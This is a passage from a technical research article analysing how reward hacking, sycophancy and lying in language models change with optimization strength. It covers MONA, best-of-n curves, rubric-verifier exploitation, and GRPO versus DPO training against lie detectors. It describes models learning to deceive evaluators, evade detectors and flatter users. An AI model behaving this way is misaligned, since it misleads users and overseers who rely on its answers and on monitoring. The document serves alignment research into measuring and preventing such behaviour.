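One of the paper's experiments distinguishes between the two explanations more directly. Farquhar and colleagues trained neural networks in Camera Dropbox with PPO, starting from a policy that always hacked. A method that was safe only because it changed the policy very little would have left the hacking in place. MONA removed it and taught the intended behaviour, in about as many steps as it needed from scratch. They show the best of three trials and report that the others looked similar.

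The other check keeps optimization myopic and changes the approval. In the loan environment, the researchers had a separate, frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The hacking returned, and nationality again influenced the decisions. Training still optimized only one step ahead, so a short horizon was not enough to prevent the hack. Because the approval now reflected an actual outcome, the policy could earn reward at the first step by helping the frozen model use the forbidden information.

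Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. They consider it safest for overseers to predict how they themselves would complete the task after the agent's action. Approval based on simulated outcomes loses much of the protection, and approval based on the real final reward recreates ordinary training. This conflicts with RLHS, which relies on simulated consequences. Simulated consequences can help against deception within one reply while making hacks that take several steps possible again.

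### Approval learned on a small budget

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy known to be good, which developers would not normally have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced this approval with one computed from two trained classifiers. One predicts the probability that an action is part of intended behaviour, the other predicts the probability that it is part of hacking, and the approval is the difference between the two.

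| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour | PPO steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with accurate approval, released data | 0% | 99.9% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released with their code, so they confirm the published contrast but are not an independent replication. The third row is new. Judged by hacking rate alone, learned approval is as good as accurate approval, but the agent trained with it failed the task in about 88 per cent of episodes.

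Heath attributes this to under-optimization and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The original runs were about 650 times as long. If each step is a single move in the grid, as is usual in the software Heath used, 1,536 steps make up only about 31 full-length episodes. None of the learned-approval runs, which had budgets of 768 to 3,072 steps, showed strong hacking, but most used a single random seed.

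Two further runs of 1,536 steps would make the result easier to interpret. An ordinary run would show whether hacking appears at all within that many steps. If it doesn't, the absence of hacking under learned approval is not evidence for the method. A run with accurate approval would show whether the agent failed for lack of training or because the learned approval was poor. Heath also suggests the second possibility, that the classifiers may have been too weak to train any coherent policy.

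Among the episodes in which the agent achieved something, 92 per cent were hacks in the ordinary run, compared with none for learned approval. This difference is not conclusive evidence for learned approval, because a barely trained agent is more likely to complete the intended behaviour by luck than the hack. The intended behaviour requires the agent to push in only one block, while the hack requires it to block the camera and then push in two.

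### Reading deception and true success together

These cases suggest comparing methods on both the rate of deception and true success. If a model trained with the new method deceives less than one trained with the ordinary method and also succeeds more often on the ground-truth measure, the new method has probably changed what training rewards. Weaker optimization of the same reward would lower deception, but the model would also miss any real skills it would have learned with more training. If deception and success are both low, too little optimization is the first explanation to consider. MONA in the coding environment fits the first pattern, and the learned-approval run fits the second.

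Success counts as "high" only if it exceeds what the ordinary method achieves at any checkpoint with a similar rate of deception. Suppose an ordinary run solves 40 per cent of problems at the start, 65 per cent halfway through and 30 per cent at the end, after it has learned to hack. A new method that finishes at 50 per cent with little deception beats the final ordinary policy, but stopping the ordinary run halfway would have been better if that checkpoint deceived just as rarely. If the new method finished at 75 per cent instead, it would pass the test, because stopping the ordinary run early could not match it.

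Passing does not show which part of the method caused the result. Extra information in the approval could produce the same pattern as a shorter horizon, so it matters that both methods received the same scores in the coding and loan environments.

When success and hacking are both low, more training can help distinguish the explanations. If Heath's agent needed more steps, its success should rise towards 99.9 per cent over a million steps while hacking stays near zero. If the classifiers are too weak, success should level off early. If the agent learns to exploit the classifiers' mistakes, hacking should rise from zero at 1,536 steps as the agent becomes more competent.

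## Drawing deception against optimization strength

Drawing a deception curve mostly means evaluating the same run many times, although experimenters have to settle several choices before they see any results.

### The procedure

1. Fix the reference policy and a set of test prompts, and use both for every method.
2. Choose the measure of strength for the horizontal axis before looking at any deception rates. In the detector example above, the new method's advantage ranged from 11 to 28 percentage points depending on the axis, so a choice made afterwards could favour either side.
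3. Save many checkpoints, or evaluate many values of n. Doubling the strength from one point to the next covers a wide range cheaply, with extra points wherever the curve bends.
4. Measure deception at every point with a ground-truth measure that the optimizer never saw. Nobody should have used it to tune settings or decide when to stop.
5. Repeat each training run with several random seeds.
6. Compare the methods only over the range of strengths that both of them reached.
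7. Plot proxy reward and true success on the same horizontal axis.

The fourth step often requires more than one measure. For sycophancy, *EvalSafetyGap* recommends separate scores for agreement, correctness and calibration, because a model can be polite to a mistaken user without endorsing the mistake. It also recommends asking the same question with the user's stated opinion reversed.

The fifth step deals with variation between training runs, which more test prompts can't reduce. Two runs of the same method can differ because they happened to sample different answers early in training, while resampling the prompts only shows how much a rate depends on the questions asked. Best-of-n involves no training, so for a fixed evaluator its results vary only with the prompts and the answers sampled.

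The last step is needed because proxy reward can rise a long way while the quality of the work stays the same. Wahi reports that an automatic search over prompts raised the rate at which a judge approved a system's rationales from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The system had adopted the vocabulary the judge favoured, and its precision in identifying defects did not change. Wahi suggests reporting how much the gap between proxy and true reward has grown since the reference policy, which separates errors that optimization amplified from errors that were there at the start. This works only if the two rewards share a scale, and the gap alone doesn't show which of them moved, so both belong on the plot.

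For best-of-n, a single pool of answers gives the whole curve. Suppose that experimenters draw M answers to a prompt and rank them by proxy reward. The answer in place j from the top is the best of a random n of them with probability

C(M − j, n − 1) / C(M, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Adding up these probabilities over the deceptive answers gives the expected deception rate for any n up to M. With a pool of 32, the estimate at n = 4 draws on many of the answers, but the estimate at n = 32 depends entirely on the top one. The pool should therefore be several times larger than the largest n of interest.

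### Two evaluators under best-of-n

Suppose 10 per cent of the reference policy's answers are deceptive. Method A's evaluator scores all of them above every honest answer, so they fill the top tenth of its ranking. Method B's evaluator is somewhat better. It ranks some honest answers first, and the deceptive ones fill the next tenth.

With method A, best-of-n returns a deceptive answer when at least one of the n draws lands in the top tenth, so the deception rate is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. With method B, it returns a deceptive answer when no draw lands in the top tenth but at least one lands in the tenth below, so the rate is 0.9ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ.

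| n | Method A deceives | Method B deceives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 17% |
| 4 | 34% | 25% |
| 6 | 47% | 27% |
| 16 | 81% | 16% |
| 64 | over 99% | 0.1% |

Method B has a lower deception rate than method A at every n above 1, but comparing them at different values of n can make method A look safer. Suppose that method B's evaluator costs less to run, so its developers use six draws while method A's developers can afford only two. Method A then deceives in 19 per cent of cases and method B in 27 per cent. Both methods draw from the same reference policy, so if tied scores are negligible, equal n also means equal KL divergence.

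The gap between the methods is 2 points at n = 2 and 20 points at n = 6. With 300 independent answers per method, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points at n = 2 and 4 points at n = 6, so the experiment would easily detect the gap at n = 6 but miss the one at n = 2. Making the gap at n = 2 twice its standard error would require almost 3,000 answers per method. A study that tested only weak optimization could therefore report no difference between two evaluators that differ greatly at n = 16.

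### Why curves rise, fall, peak or turn back

On average, best-of-n returns an answer n/(n + 1) of the way up the ranking, which is the middle for n = 1, the 90th percentile for n = 9 and the 99th for n = 99. As n grows, the deception rate reflects a narrower band at the top of the ranking, and the shape of the curve depends on how deceptive answers are distributed across the ranking.

Method A's curve rises throughout because its top band is entirely deceptive. If the evaluator had instead ranked the deceptive answers at the bottom, the rate would be 0.1ⁿ, which falls from 10 per cent with one draw to 1 per cent with two. Method B's curve peaks at n = 6. At first, more draws move selection from the lower 80 per cent of the ranking, which is honest, into the top fifth, half of which is deceptive. Further draws move it into the top tenth, which is honest.

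A curve can also fall first and rise later. Suppose that method C's evaluator ranks nine out of ten deceptive answers at the bottom, but the tenth is so convincing that it scores above everything else. The deception rate is then 0.09ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ. It drops from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent with the second draw, because selection almost never returns an answer from the bottom. But each further draw makes it more likely that the sample includes one of the convincing deceptive answers, which are 1 per cent of all answers. The rate passes its starting level at n = 11 and reaches 47 per cent at n = 64. Someone who tested only up to n = 4 would report that selection cuts deception by more than half.

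Rare answers can reverse a trend in this way because they seldom appear among the candidates at low strength, and at high strength selection returns them whenever they do appear. Under exponential tilting, a rare answer dominates at a lower strength if its reward is enormous, as in the case Shapira and colleagues constructed.

An error in the evaluator doesn't always bend the curve. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It ranks answers exactly as the true reward does, so selecting with it can't systematically lower quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which pushing selection too far must reduce true reward, and proposes HedgeTune, a method for finding the best setting before that happens.

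### Summarizing curves that cross

Methods B and C have curves that cross between n = 16 and n = 17:

| n | Method B deceives | Method C deceives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 24.7% | 3.9% |
| 8 | 26.3% | 7.7% |
| 16 | 15.7% | 14.9% |
| 32 | 3.4% | 27.5% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 47.4% |

Averaging each column is an unreliable way to rank the methods, because the result depends on where the experimenters stopped. Over the first six rows, method B averages 16.2 per cent and method C 11.1. Adding the last row changes the averages to 13.9 and 16.3, which reverses the ranking. The area under the curve has the same problem, and it also changes if the results are plotted against n instead of log n.

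A better summary gives the strength at which the curves cross and the size of the difference on each side. Deception is 19 points lower with method C than with method B at n = 8, and 24 points higher at n = 32. With 300 answers per method, the 95 per cent interval for the crossing point would extend about three draws either way, so it would be misleading to recommend method C at n = 15 and method B at n = 18.

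Developers who know how strongly they will optimize can then compare the methods on the side of the crossing that applies to them. Those who don't may prefer to compare each method's worst rate within a stated range. Up to n = 16, the worst rates are 27 per cent for method B and 15 per cent for method C, but up to n = 64 they are 27 and 47 per cent. The range therefore has to appear next to the rate. If one method's curve ends before the crossing, the comparison can't rule out a reversal under stronger optimization.

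### Measured curves of sycophancy

In the tests described above, Shapira and colleagues examined whether one can predict the direction of such a curve from the reward. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, answers that agreed with the user's mistake earned a higher average reward than answers that corrected it. This share was similar for three reward models with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, so using a larger reward model did not help.

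The researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of this difference and ran best-of-n on each group, using a Llama 3 model that had been through supervised training but not reinforcement learning. As n grew, the share of prompts on which the selected answer agreed with the user's mistake rose in the first group and fell in the second. They had sorted the prompts using answers from models other than the one they tested, so the split did not depend on the results it was meant to predict.

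A single curve for all the prompts would have mixed these opposite trends and might have looked flat. For example, if sycophancy rises by 20 percentage points on 35 per cent of the prompts and falls by 11 on the rest, the overall rate hardly changes. Separate curves for groups of prompts are therefore worth drawing, provided that experimenters define the groups beforehand.

Shapira and colleagues also tested a model trained with PPO from the same starting point and found it more sycophantic than the starting model. They measured only the finished run, so the result doesn't show how sycophantic the model was earlier in the run. Without a measure of the run's optimization strength, the result also can't be plotted on the best-of-n curve.

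Curves of this kind go back at least to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues measured three types of sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy is praising a text more when the user claims to like it, answer sycophancy is changing an answer to fit the user's belief, and mimicry sycophancy is repeating a user's mistake, in this case by discussing a famous poem under the wrong poet's name. They optimized against the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2.

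As n rose from 1 to 32 in best-of-n sampling, answer and mimicry sycophancy fell. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same preference model, feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose. The choice of algorithm is only one possible reason that mimicry moved in opposite directions, because best-of-n sampled from an older model, a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and reinforcement learning used its own mixture of prompts. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on details of the optimization and leave the cause open. They also note that sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so the preference model does not account for all of the sycophancy at the end of the curve.

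The same experiment contains an early matched comparison. The researchers made a second evaluator by adding a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. With the same number of samples, this evaluator consistently selected less sycophantic answers than the original. Best-of-n with the original preference model had already reduced two types of sycophancy, but this small change reduced them further, so a falling curve is weak evidence of a good evaluator.

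Sharma and colleagues tested much stronger optimization, using 266 common misconceptions. They instructed a model to agree convincingly with the user, then had a preference model select the best of 4,096 answers. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was still sycophantic about 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for an ideal evaluator that always prefers a truthful answer. The ideal evaluator fails only when none of the answers is truthful, which accounts for about 25 of the 75 percentage points. The other 50 come from the preference model choosing a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available. Experimenters can easily simulate an ideal evaluator wherever they have ground-truth labels, and its curve shows the lowest deception rate that selection could reach.

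Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared pairs of reinforcement learning runs at equal numbers of steps. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. For each value, they trained one model with a judge told to prioritize it and another with a judge told to prioritize its opposite. They measured inappropriate agreement, in which the model endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that called for correction.

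| GRPO steps | Extra inappropriate agreement when the judge emphasized the value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

After 1,000 steps with these judges, the emphasized run had the higher rate in all 20 pairs, averaging 39.9 per cent against 36.9 per cent for the other runs. The gap of about 3 points was still growing, so it could be larger in a longer run. The researchers had picked values likely to show an effect; with 20 values picked at random, the gaps went in both directions.

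### Errors in the ground-truth measure

People or models also assign the labels on the vertical axis, and they make mistakes. If the true deception rate is D, the measured rate is

D′ = f + D · (1 − f − m)

where f is the share of honest answers that the measure wrongly labels deceptive and m is the share of deceptive answers that it misses. Suppose f is 5 per cent and m is 15 per cent. At n = 6, methods A and B would then appear to deceive in 43 and 27 per cent of cases, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 16. As long as f and m stay constant and are the same for both methods, the curves are flatter than they should be, but their peaks and crossings stay where they are.

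The grader used by Bhattacharjee and colleagues agreed with human judgements on about 92 per cent of items in one test and 93 per cent in another, so its error rate is more than twice the final gap of 2.95 points. Errors equally common in both runs of a pair would have made the gap look smaller, but errors favouring one side could have created it, for instance if the grader mistook a warm tone for agreement. The evaluation did at least use a different prompt from the training judge, along with prepared notes on whether each of the user's claims was valid.

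Errors that change with strength are more harmful. Optimization favours the deceptive answers that are hardest to recognize, and the grader may miss more of them for the same reasons the evaluator did. Suppose the grader misses 15 per cent of method A's deceptive answers at n = 4 but 60 per cent at n = 16. The measured rates are then 33 and 34 per cent, so the curve looks flat although the true rate climbs from 34 to 81 per cent. To detect this, experimenters need experts to check a random sample of the grader's labels for each method at several strengths. They can then estimate f and m at each point and solve the formula for D.

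Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues give an unusually detailed example of a checked measure in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. Each question has a rubric of weighted criteria, such as facts the answer should mention. A language model called the verifier checks which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. One pair of runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and the other pair used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. All other training settings were the same.

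Every 25 steps, a panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers to 300 test questions using the same rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the verifier had credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, and calculated the weighted share that all three models rejected.

| Verifier | Medical: new credits rejected | Science: new credits rejected |
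|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In training with the weak verifier, the verifier's reward rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. This is evaluator deception as defined here, since the answers led the verifier to credit things they did not contain. However, the table covers only the newest credits, so it does not show what share of all credits were wrong. Some criteria will also switch between met and unmet by chance when the policy writes a new answer, and these switches probably make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows.

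The reliability of these figures depends on the panel. On about 3,200 expert labels in each field, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to passes and fails and has a maximum of 100. Their unanimous verdict scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. Mahmoud and colleagues compare this to the agreement between human experts. Yet each panel member matched the majority of the other two on 95 to 97 per cent of criteria. Macro-F1 and percentage agreement are different scales, but three judges who made independent mistakes would be unlikely to agree so often. The judges may tend to make the same mistakes, or the experts' labels may be inconsistent. In either case, a third judge of the same kind is less of a check than it seems.

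The strong verifier scored 80.2 and 80.1 on the same expert labels, as good as the panel. There is therefore little reason to assume that the panel is right when the two disagree, and some of the 15 to 28 per cent of credits that it rejected may be the panel's errors. The contrast with the weak verifier, which scored 76.3 and 74.5, is better supported, because a constant error in the panel could not produce a rise from 39 to 65 per cent. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in the medical task, although each configuration had only one training run. The experts labelled answers written by older models, not answers that training had optimized to satisfy a verifier, so the panel's accuracy at high optimization strength is unknown.

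HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, supports the main contrast. The weak-verifier model's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, when the strong-verifier model scored 0.316. Stopping the weak run at its peak would have closed about two-fifths of the final gap, so training the weak run for too long does not explain most of the strong verifier's advantage.

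A ground-truth measure can also share a flaw with the proxy. The panel used the same rubrics as the verifiers, which isolated the verifiers' mistakes but meant the panel could not detect anything the rubrics omitted. Using the rubrics to compare medical answers, the three panel models preferred the final strong-verifier model to the untrained one on 85.8 per cent of questions. They preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they judged overall quality without a rubric. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalized errors. The curve of verifier mistakes stayed flat while quality declined, and only the comparison without a rubric detected the decline.

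Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to choose a stopping point without the panel, which would leave the panel free for evaluation. They sample answers with the rubric in the model's prompt, then compare the probability the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, whereas the verifier's reward peaked at or near the end of training. But this measure also depends on the rubric, so it would probably have missed the decline that appeared when the judges had no rubric.

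## Lie detectors in training: the comparison of GRPO with DPO

In experiments with lie detectors, Cundy and Gleave found that GRPO could produce policies that lied in more than 85 per cent of their answers, while DPO's policies, trained with the same preference labels and starting model, stayed below 25 per cent at realistic detection rates. They didn't equalize how strongly the two algorithms optimized, so either the algorithm or its strength could be responsible for the difference.

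### A detector that assists cheap labellers

The dataset, DolusChat, contains about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. Cundy and Gleave used 5 per cent of it to build the detector, 90 per cent for preference training and 5 per cent for the final test. The detector scores each answer and flags those above a threshold that the experimenters choose. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more truthful answers. Catching over 99 per cent of the lies meant flagging more than 10 per cent of the truthful answers.

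A fixed rule simulates the labellers. Under this rule, cheap labellers prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector flags it, in which case an expensive labeller reviews it and marks it down. An undetected lie earns a reward of 2, the truth earns 1 and a detected lie earns −1. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these rewards into preferences, so the labels favour an undetected lie over the truth 73 per cent of the time. Cundy and Gleave say the labels favour a detected lie over the truth 5 per cent of the time. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, gives 12 per cent, which is what the stated rewards imply.

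Most runs used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and some used versions with 1 and 3 billion. Both algorithms shared a reference policy, which was produced by supervised training on the preferred answers. DPO then trained directly on the labelled pairs, while GRPO trained against a reward model fitted to the same pairs.

The detector leaves an incentive to lie. If it catches a share t of a policy's lies, the average lie earns 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t. Telling the truth earns 1, so lying without regard to the detector earns more only when the detector catches fewer than a third of lies. But a policy that told only undetected lies would earn 2 every time, the highest reward available, however few of its lies went undetected before.

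The tilted policy described earlier shows what this incentive does at different strengths. Suppose that the reference policy lies in 22 per cent of its answers, as the 8-billion-parameter Llama did before any of this training. With an exact reward and complete training, the deception rates would be:

| KL penalty coefficient | Detector catches 70% of lies | Detector catches 95% of lies |
|---|---|---|
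| Reference policy | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 20.4% | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 38.6% | 9.8% |
| 0.25 | 82.2% | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | over 99% | over 99% |

Mild optimization makes lies rarer, because most of them get a reward of −1. Stronger optimization favors the lies that the detector misses. With a better detector, this takes more optimization but still happens. Cundy and Gleave's default KL coefficient for GRPO was 0.1, yet some of their GRPO policies were honest. Either the learned reward differed from the exact one, or training stopped well short of the optimum.

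### What the runs showed

As the detector became less sensitive, deception rose abruptly under GRPO and gradually under DPO. Cundy and Gleave place the GRPO rise at different points between detection rates of 60 and 75 per cent, and at lower rates the GRPO policies lied in more than 85 per cent of answers. They examined three policies more closely on 100 prompts each. One GRPO policy lied in 8 per cent of answers when the detector had caught 95 per cent of lies in the training data, and another lied in 93 per cent when it had caught 57 per cent. A DPO policy lied in 15 per cent at a detection rate of 82 per cent. There was no clear trend with model size.

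The effect of the KL penalty depended on how many lies the detector caught. When the detector caught about 70 per cent of lies, deception under GRPO increased as the KL coefficient fell, and below 0.05 about 90 per cent of answers were undetected lies. The answers also became formulaic, which suggests overoptimization. When the detector caught about 90 per cent, the coefficient mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave think that the reward model then has too few examples of undetected lies to learn that labellers prefer them.

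A second reward model supports this explanation. The researchers trained it on the exact reward values instead of noisy preferences, to imitate a more powerful reward model. Using this model generally led to more deception, and GRPO produced honest policies only at detection rates above about 75 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for the ordinary reward model. At a detection rate of 88 per cent, the second model recognized about 35 per cent of undetected lies, and the policy's deception rate was about 25 per cent. At a detection rate of 70 per cent, those figures were about 55 and 90 per cent. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a modest change in the reward model could alone explain the jump in deception.

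Strong optimization could account for the rest. With a coefficient of 0.1, the tilted policy multiplies the odds of lying by about 2.7 for every 0.1 points by which the reward model scores lies above honest answers. Suppose that a weaker detector raises this difference from −0.1 to 0.3. A policy that was deceptive 22 per cent of the time before training would then end up at 85 per cent instead of 9. With a coefficient of 1, it would end up at 28 per cent instead of 20. The abrupt rise under GRPO and the gradual one under DPO are therefore what we would expect if both methods optimized the same objective, GRPO strongly and DPO weakly.

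DPO's deception rate hardly changed with the coefficient and stayed below 10 per cent even when the coefficient was very low. But Cundy and Gleave varied DPO's coefficient only at a detection rate of about 90 per cent, where it had little effect on GRPO either. The sweep therefore does not show how DPO would behave at a detection rate of 70 per cent, where the coefficient affected GRPO most.

### Exploration and strength

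Cundy and Gleave attribute the gap between the algorithms to exploration, the range of answers evaluated during training. GRPO samples eight answers to each prompt and can compare the lies among them, but DPO's training pairs never contain two lies. A model trained with DPO can learn that labellers sometimes prefer lies, but it has much less opportunity to learn which lies they prefer.

Exploration differs from optimization strength. A long DPO run with a tiny KL penalty optimizes hard towards the preferred answers in its data without sampling new ones. Low deception under DPO could mean that the data lacked answers that exploit the labellers, or that DPO optimized the objective less.

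Cundy and Gleave compare DPO's results with a benchmark policy that lies as often as the labellers prefer lies. By their figures, this policy's rate of lying would rise in a straight line from 5 per cent when the detector catches every lie to 73 per cent when it catches none. DPO came much closer to this line than GRPO did, which they take as a sign that DPO may be largely unable to learn to fool the detector.

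A policy can also fall on the benchmark line because it was optimized weakly, regardless of what it was able to explore. If the reference policy gives two answers with equal probability, a tilted policy with a penalty coefficient of 1, ten times GRPO's default, chooses each answer exactly as often as the Bradley–Terry labellers do.

We can estimate the effect of missing exploration separately by considering a policy that can only choose between the two stored answers but does so perfectly. It would lie whenever the stored lie had escaped the detector, so its deception rate would be 1 − t.

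| Share of lies caught | Policy that copies the labellers' rates | Perfect choice between stored answers | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8–15% | 5% | GRPO: 8% |
| 82% | 17–23% | 18% | DPO: 15% |
| 57% | 34–38% | 43% | GRPO: 93% |

The lower end of each range assumes that labellers prefer detected lies 5 per cent of the time, and the upper end 12 per cent. With 100 prompts, DPO's 15 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is consistent with weak optimization and with strong optimization of a fixed set of answers. The two predictions are easier to distinguish at lower detection rates. They are also close together at 90 per cent detection, where the perfect chooser would lie only 10 per cent of the time, so the sweep of DPO's coefficient could hardly have revealed much deception.

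GRPO's 93 per cent is far above both predictions. The policy must have lied on many prompts where the detector would have caught the stored lie. This is good evidence that GRPO found something beyond the stored answers, but it doesn't show that DPO would stay honest if trained harder. DPO isn't fully confined to the stored answers either, since raising the probability of one answer also changes the probability of similar ones.

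### The missing comparison

The paper's results and training appendices give settings and running times, but not the KL divergence that each policy reached. They give reward model scores only for the three policies examined closely. Each of those policies was trained with a different detector, so the labels behind the scores also differed.

The training settings don't show which algorithm optimized harder. DPO made two passes through 58,500 pairs in batches of 256, or about 460 updates. GRPO sampled 150,000 answers and made about 590 updates, if each batch of 512 gave two. On the same two processors, DPO took about 4 hours and GRPO took about 14, including training its reward model. GRPO therefore used much more compute for a fairly similar number of updates, but neither measure shows how far the policies moved from their starting points.

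A direct test would compare GRPO checkpoints with DPO models matched for KL divergence. The DPO models would be trained with different coefficients and durations, and the comparison would be repeated at several detection rates, including 57 and 70 per cent. With three detection rates, two random seeds and four DPO settings, the test would take roughly 380 processor-hours at the paper's reported speeds, compared with about 2,800 for the paper's final results.

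If an early GRPO checkpoint lied as rarely as a DPO model at the same KL divergence, stopping GRPO early would reduce lying as much as using DPO. If the checkpoint lied much more often, the DPO policy's smaller movement could not fully explain why it lied less. Some doubt would remain, because more of DPO's divergence might come from changes that don't affect the reward model's score. The experimenters should therefore also compare the policies at equal scores from one reward model, preferably the one GRPO used, since DPO learned from the same labels as that model.

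That second comparison has a peculiar weakness on this dataset. If a policy gives undetected lies in a share u of its answers and detected lies in a share c, its average exact reward is

1 + u − 2c

A policy can score above 1 only by telling undetected lies. Two policies with equal scores and hardly any detected lies must therefore deceive equally often, whatever algorithm produced them. A learned reward model may also respond to style, which weakens the link between score and deception, but matching on its score would still remove much of the difference the experimenters want to measure. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that DolusChat has no measure of answer quality. If some truthful answers were better than others, policies could raise their scores honestly, and a comparison at equal scores would be more informative.

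To isolate the effect of exploration, the experimenters could also run DPO on fresh pairs, where the current policy writes both answers and GRPO's reward model labels them. If this version led to more deception than ordinary DPO at equal KL divergence, access to new answers would be the likely cause. The experimenters could check this with less compute by using the same reward model for best-of-n sampling from the reference policy, which explores without any training.

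### Later runs with KL divergence held constant

Hollinsworth and colleagues kept KL divergence near 0.15 by adjusting the penalty coefficient throughout training. They chose this value to overlap with the range in the earlier experiments. They trained Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion, using CISPO, a variant of GRPO. Detectors that were sensitive enough again led to mostly honest policies. When the detector caught 99 per cent of lies, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34 per cent for the smallest Llama to 14 per cent for the largest.

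With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, deception changed less steeply with the detection rate than in the original experiment. Hollinsworth and colleagues think this is probably mainly because KL divergence was controlled and the reward model was trained for less time. Part of the original jump may therefore have come from differences in optimization strength among the GRPO runs. At a fixed KL coefficient, a weaker detector could let the policy move further because it makes lying more rewarding.

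The coefficients needed to hold the divergence constant give some support for this. In one set of runs, the median coefficient was about 0.2 at detection rates of 70 and 80 per cent but 0.09 at 98 per cent. However, the median was 0.13 at the lowest detection rate, 59 per cent, which doesn't fit the pattern. These figures also come from a single random seed.

The meaning of a divergence of 0.15 also depends on whether it is the total for an answer or an average per token. At a detection rate of 70 per cent, the reference policy lied in 47 per cent of answers and the trained policy in 74 per cent. That change alone requires a divergence of at least 0.15 nats per answer. If 0.15 is the total for an answer, the increase in lying accounts for almost all of it. If it is an average per token, the divergence for a 50-token answer is 7.5 nats, and most of that could have come from changes unrelated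 to deception. Anyone comparing these runs with a DPO model would need to calculate both divergences the same way.

The follow-up also gives reason to doubt the original deception rates. Both papers used GPT-4o as the grader, but Hollinsworth and colleagues gave it stricter instructions:

| Model | Deceptive under the original instructions | Deceptive under the stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|
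| Before any training | 23.5% | 30.0% |
| Reference policy | 39.0% | 47.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57.5% | 74.0% |

For the last of these models, a person checked the 33 disagreements without seeing the grader's labels and agreed with the stricter instructions in 28. The original grader therefore missed more deception after reinforcement learning than before it, and Cundy and Gleave's rates for GRPO may be too low. There is no corresponding check for DPO, so the size of the gap between the algorithms is uncertain, and repeating the runs would not remove that uncertainty.

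Hollinsworth and colleagues did not train any models with DPO because they wanted to study the setting where deception was most likely to emerge, and they considered DPO's limited exploration a poor stress test. This made sense for testing the detector, but it leaves the comparison of GRPO with DPO unreplicated at controlled KL divergence.

Other work in 2026 makes the detector's score part of the reward, which gives the policy a more direct incentive to evade it. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that a strong enough KL penalty, or enough weight on the detector's score, prevented evasion. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) compares several monitors in a similar setup with a very low KL coefficient of 0.0001. All its runs share that coefficient and the same training budget, so neither setting can explain differences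 between them. But the monitors change the reward, so the runs may still have reached different KL divergences.

### Two readings of the advice

Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90 per cent of lies, off-policy algorithms such as DPO, strong regularization towards a trusted and honest reference policy, and additional monitoring with detectors not used in training.

The first condition may be hard to meet outside the laboratory. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports that on unfamiliar kinds of lies, detectors trained for the task barely beat models that were only prompted to look for lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their own detector on lies that models told without being instructed to deceive. It flagged 9 per cent of those from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2 per cent of those from a 70-billion-parameter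 one. They don't conclude that the detector is broken, because these lies are subtle and some disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer does. But at such rates, a policy would gain by lying even if it took no account of the detector.

The advice on algorithms and regularization can be read as a case for deliberately weak optimization. Developers who know that their reward favours undetected lies have good reason not to maximize it. A strong regularization penalty limits the damage without requiring anyone to recognize deception during the run. DPO's gradual response is also an advantage in itself, because if a detector catches 65 per cent of lies instead of the expected 80, a DPO policy becomes somewhat more deceptive, while a GRPO policy may become deceptive almost all the time.

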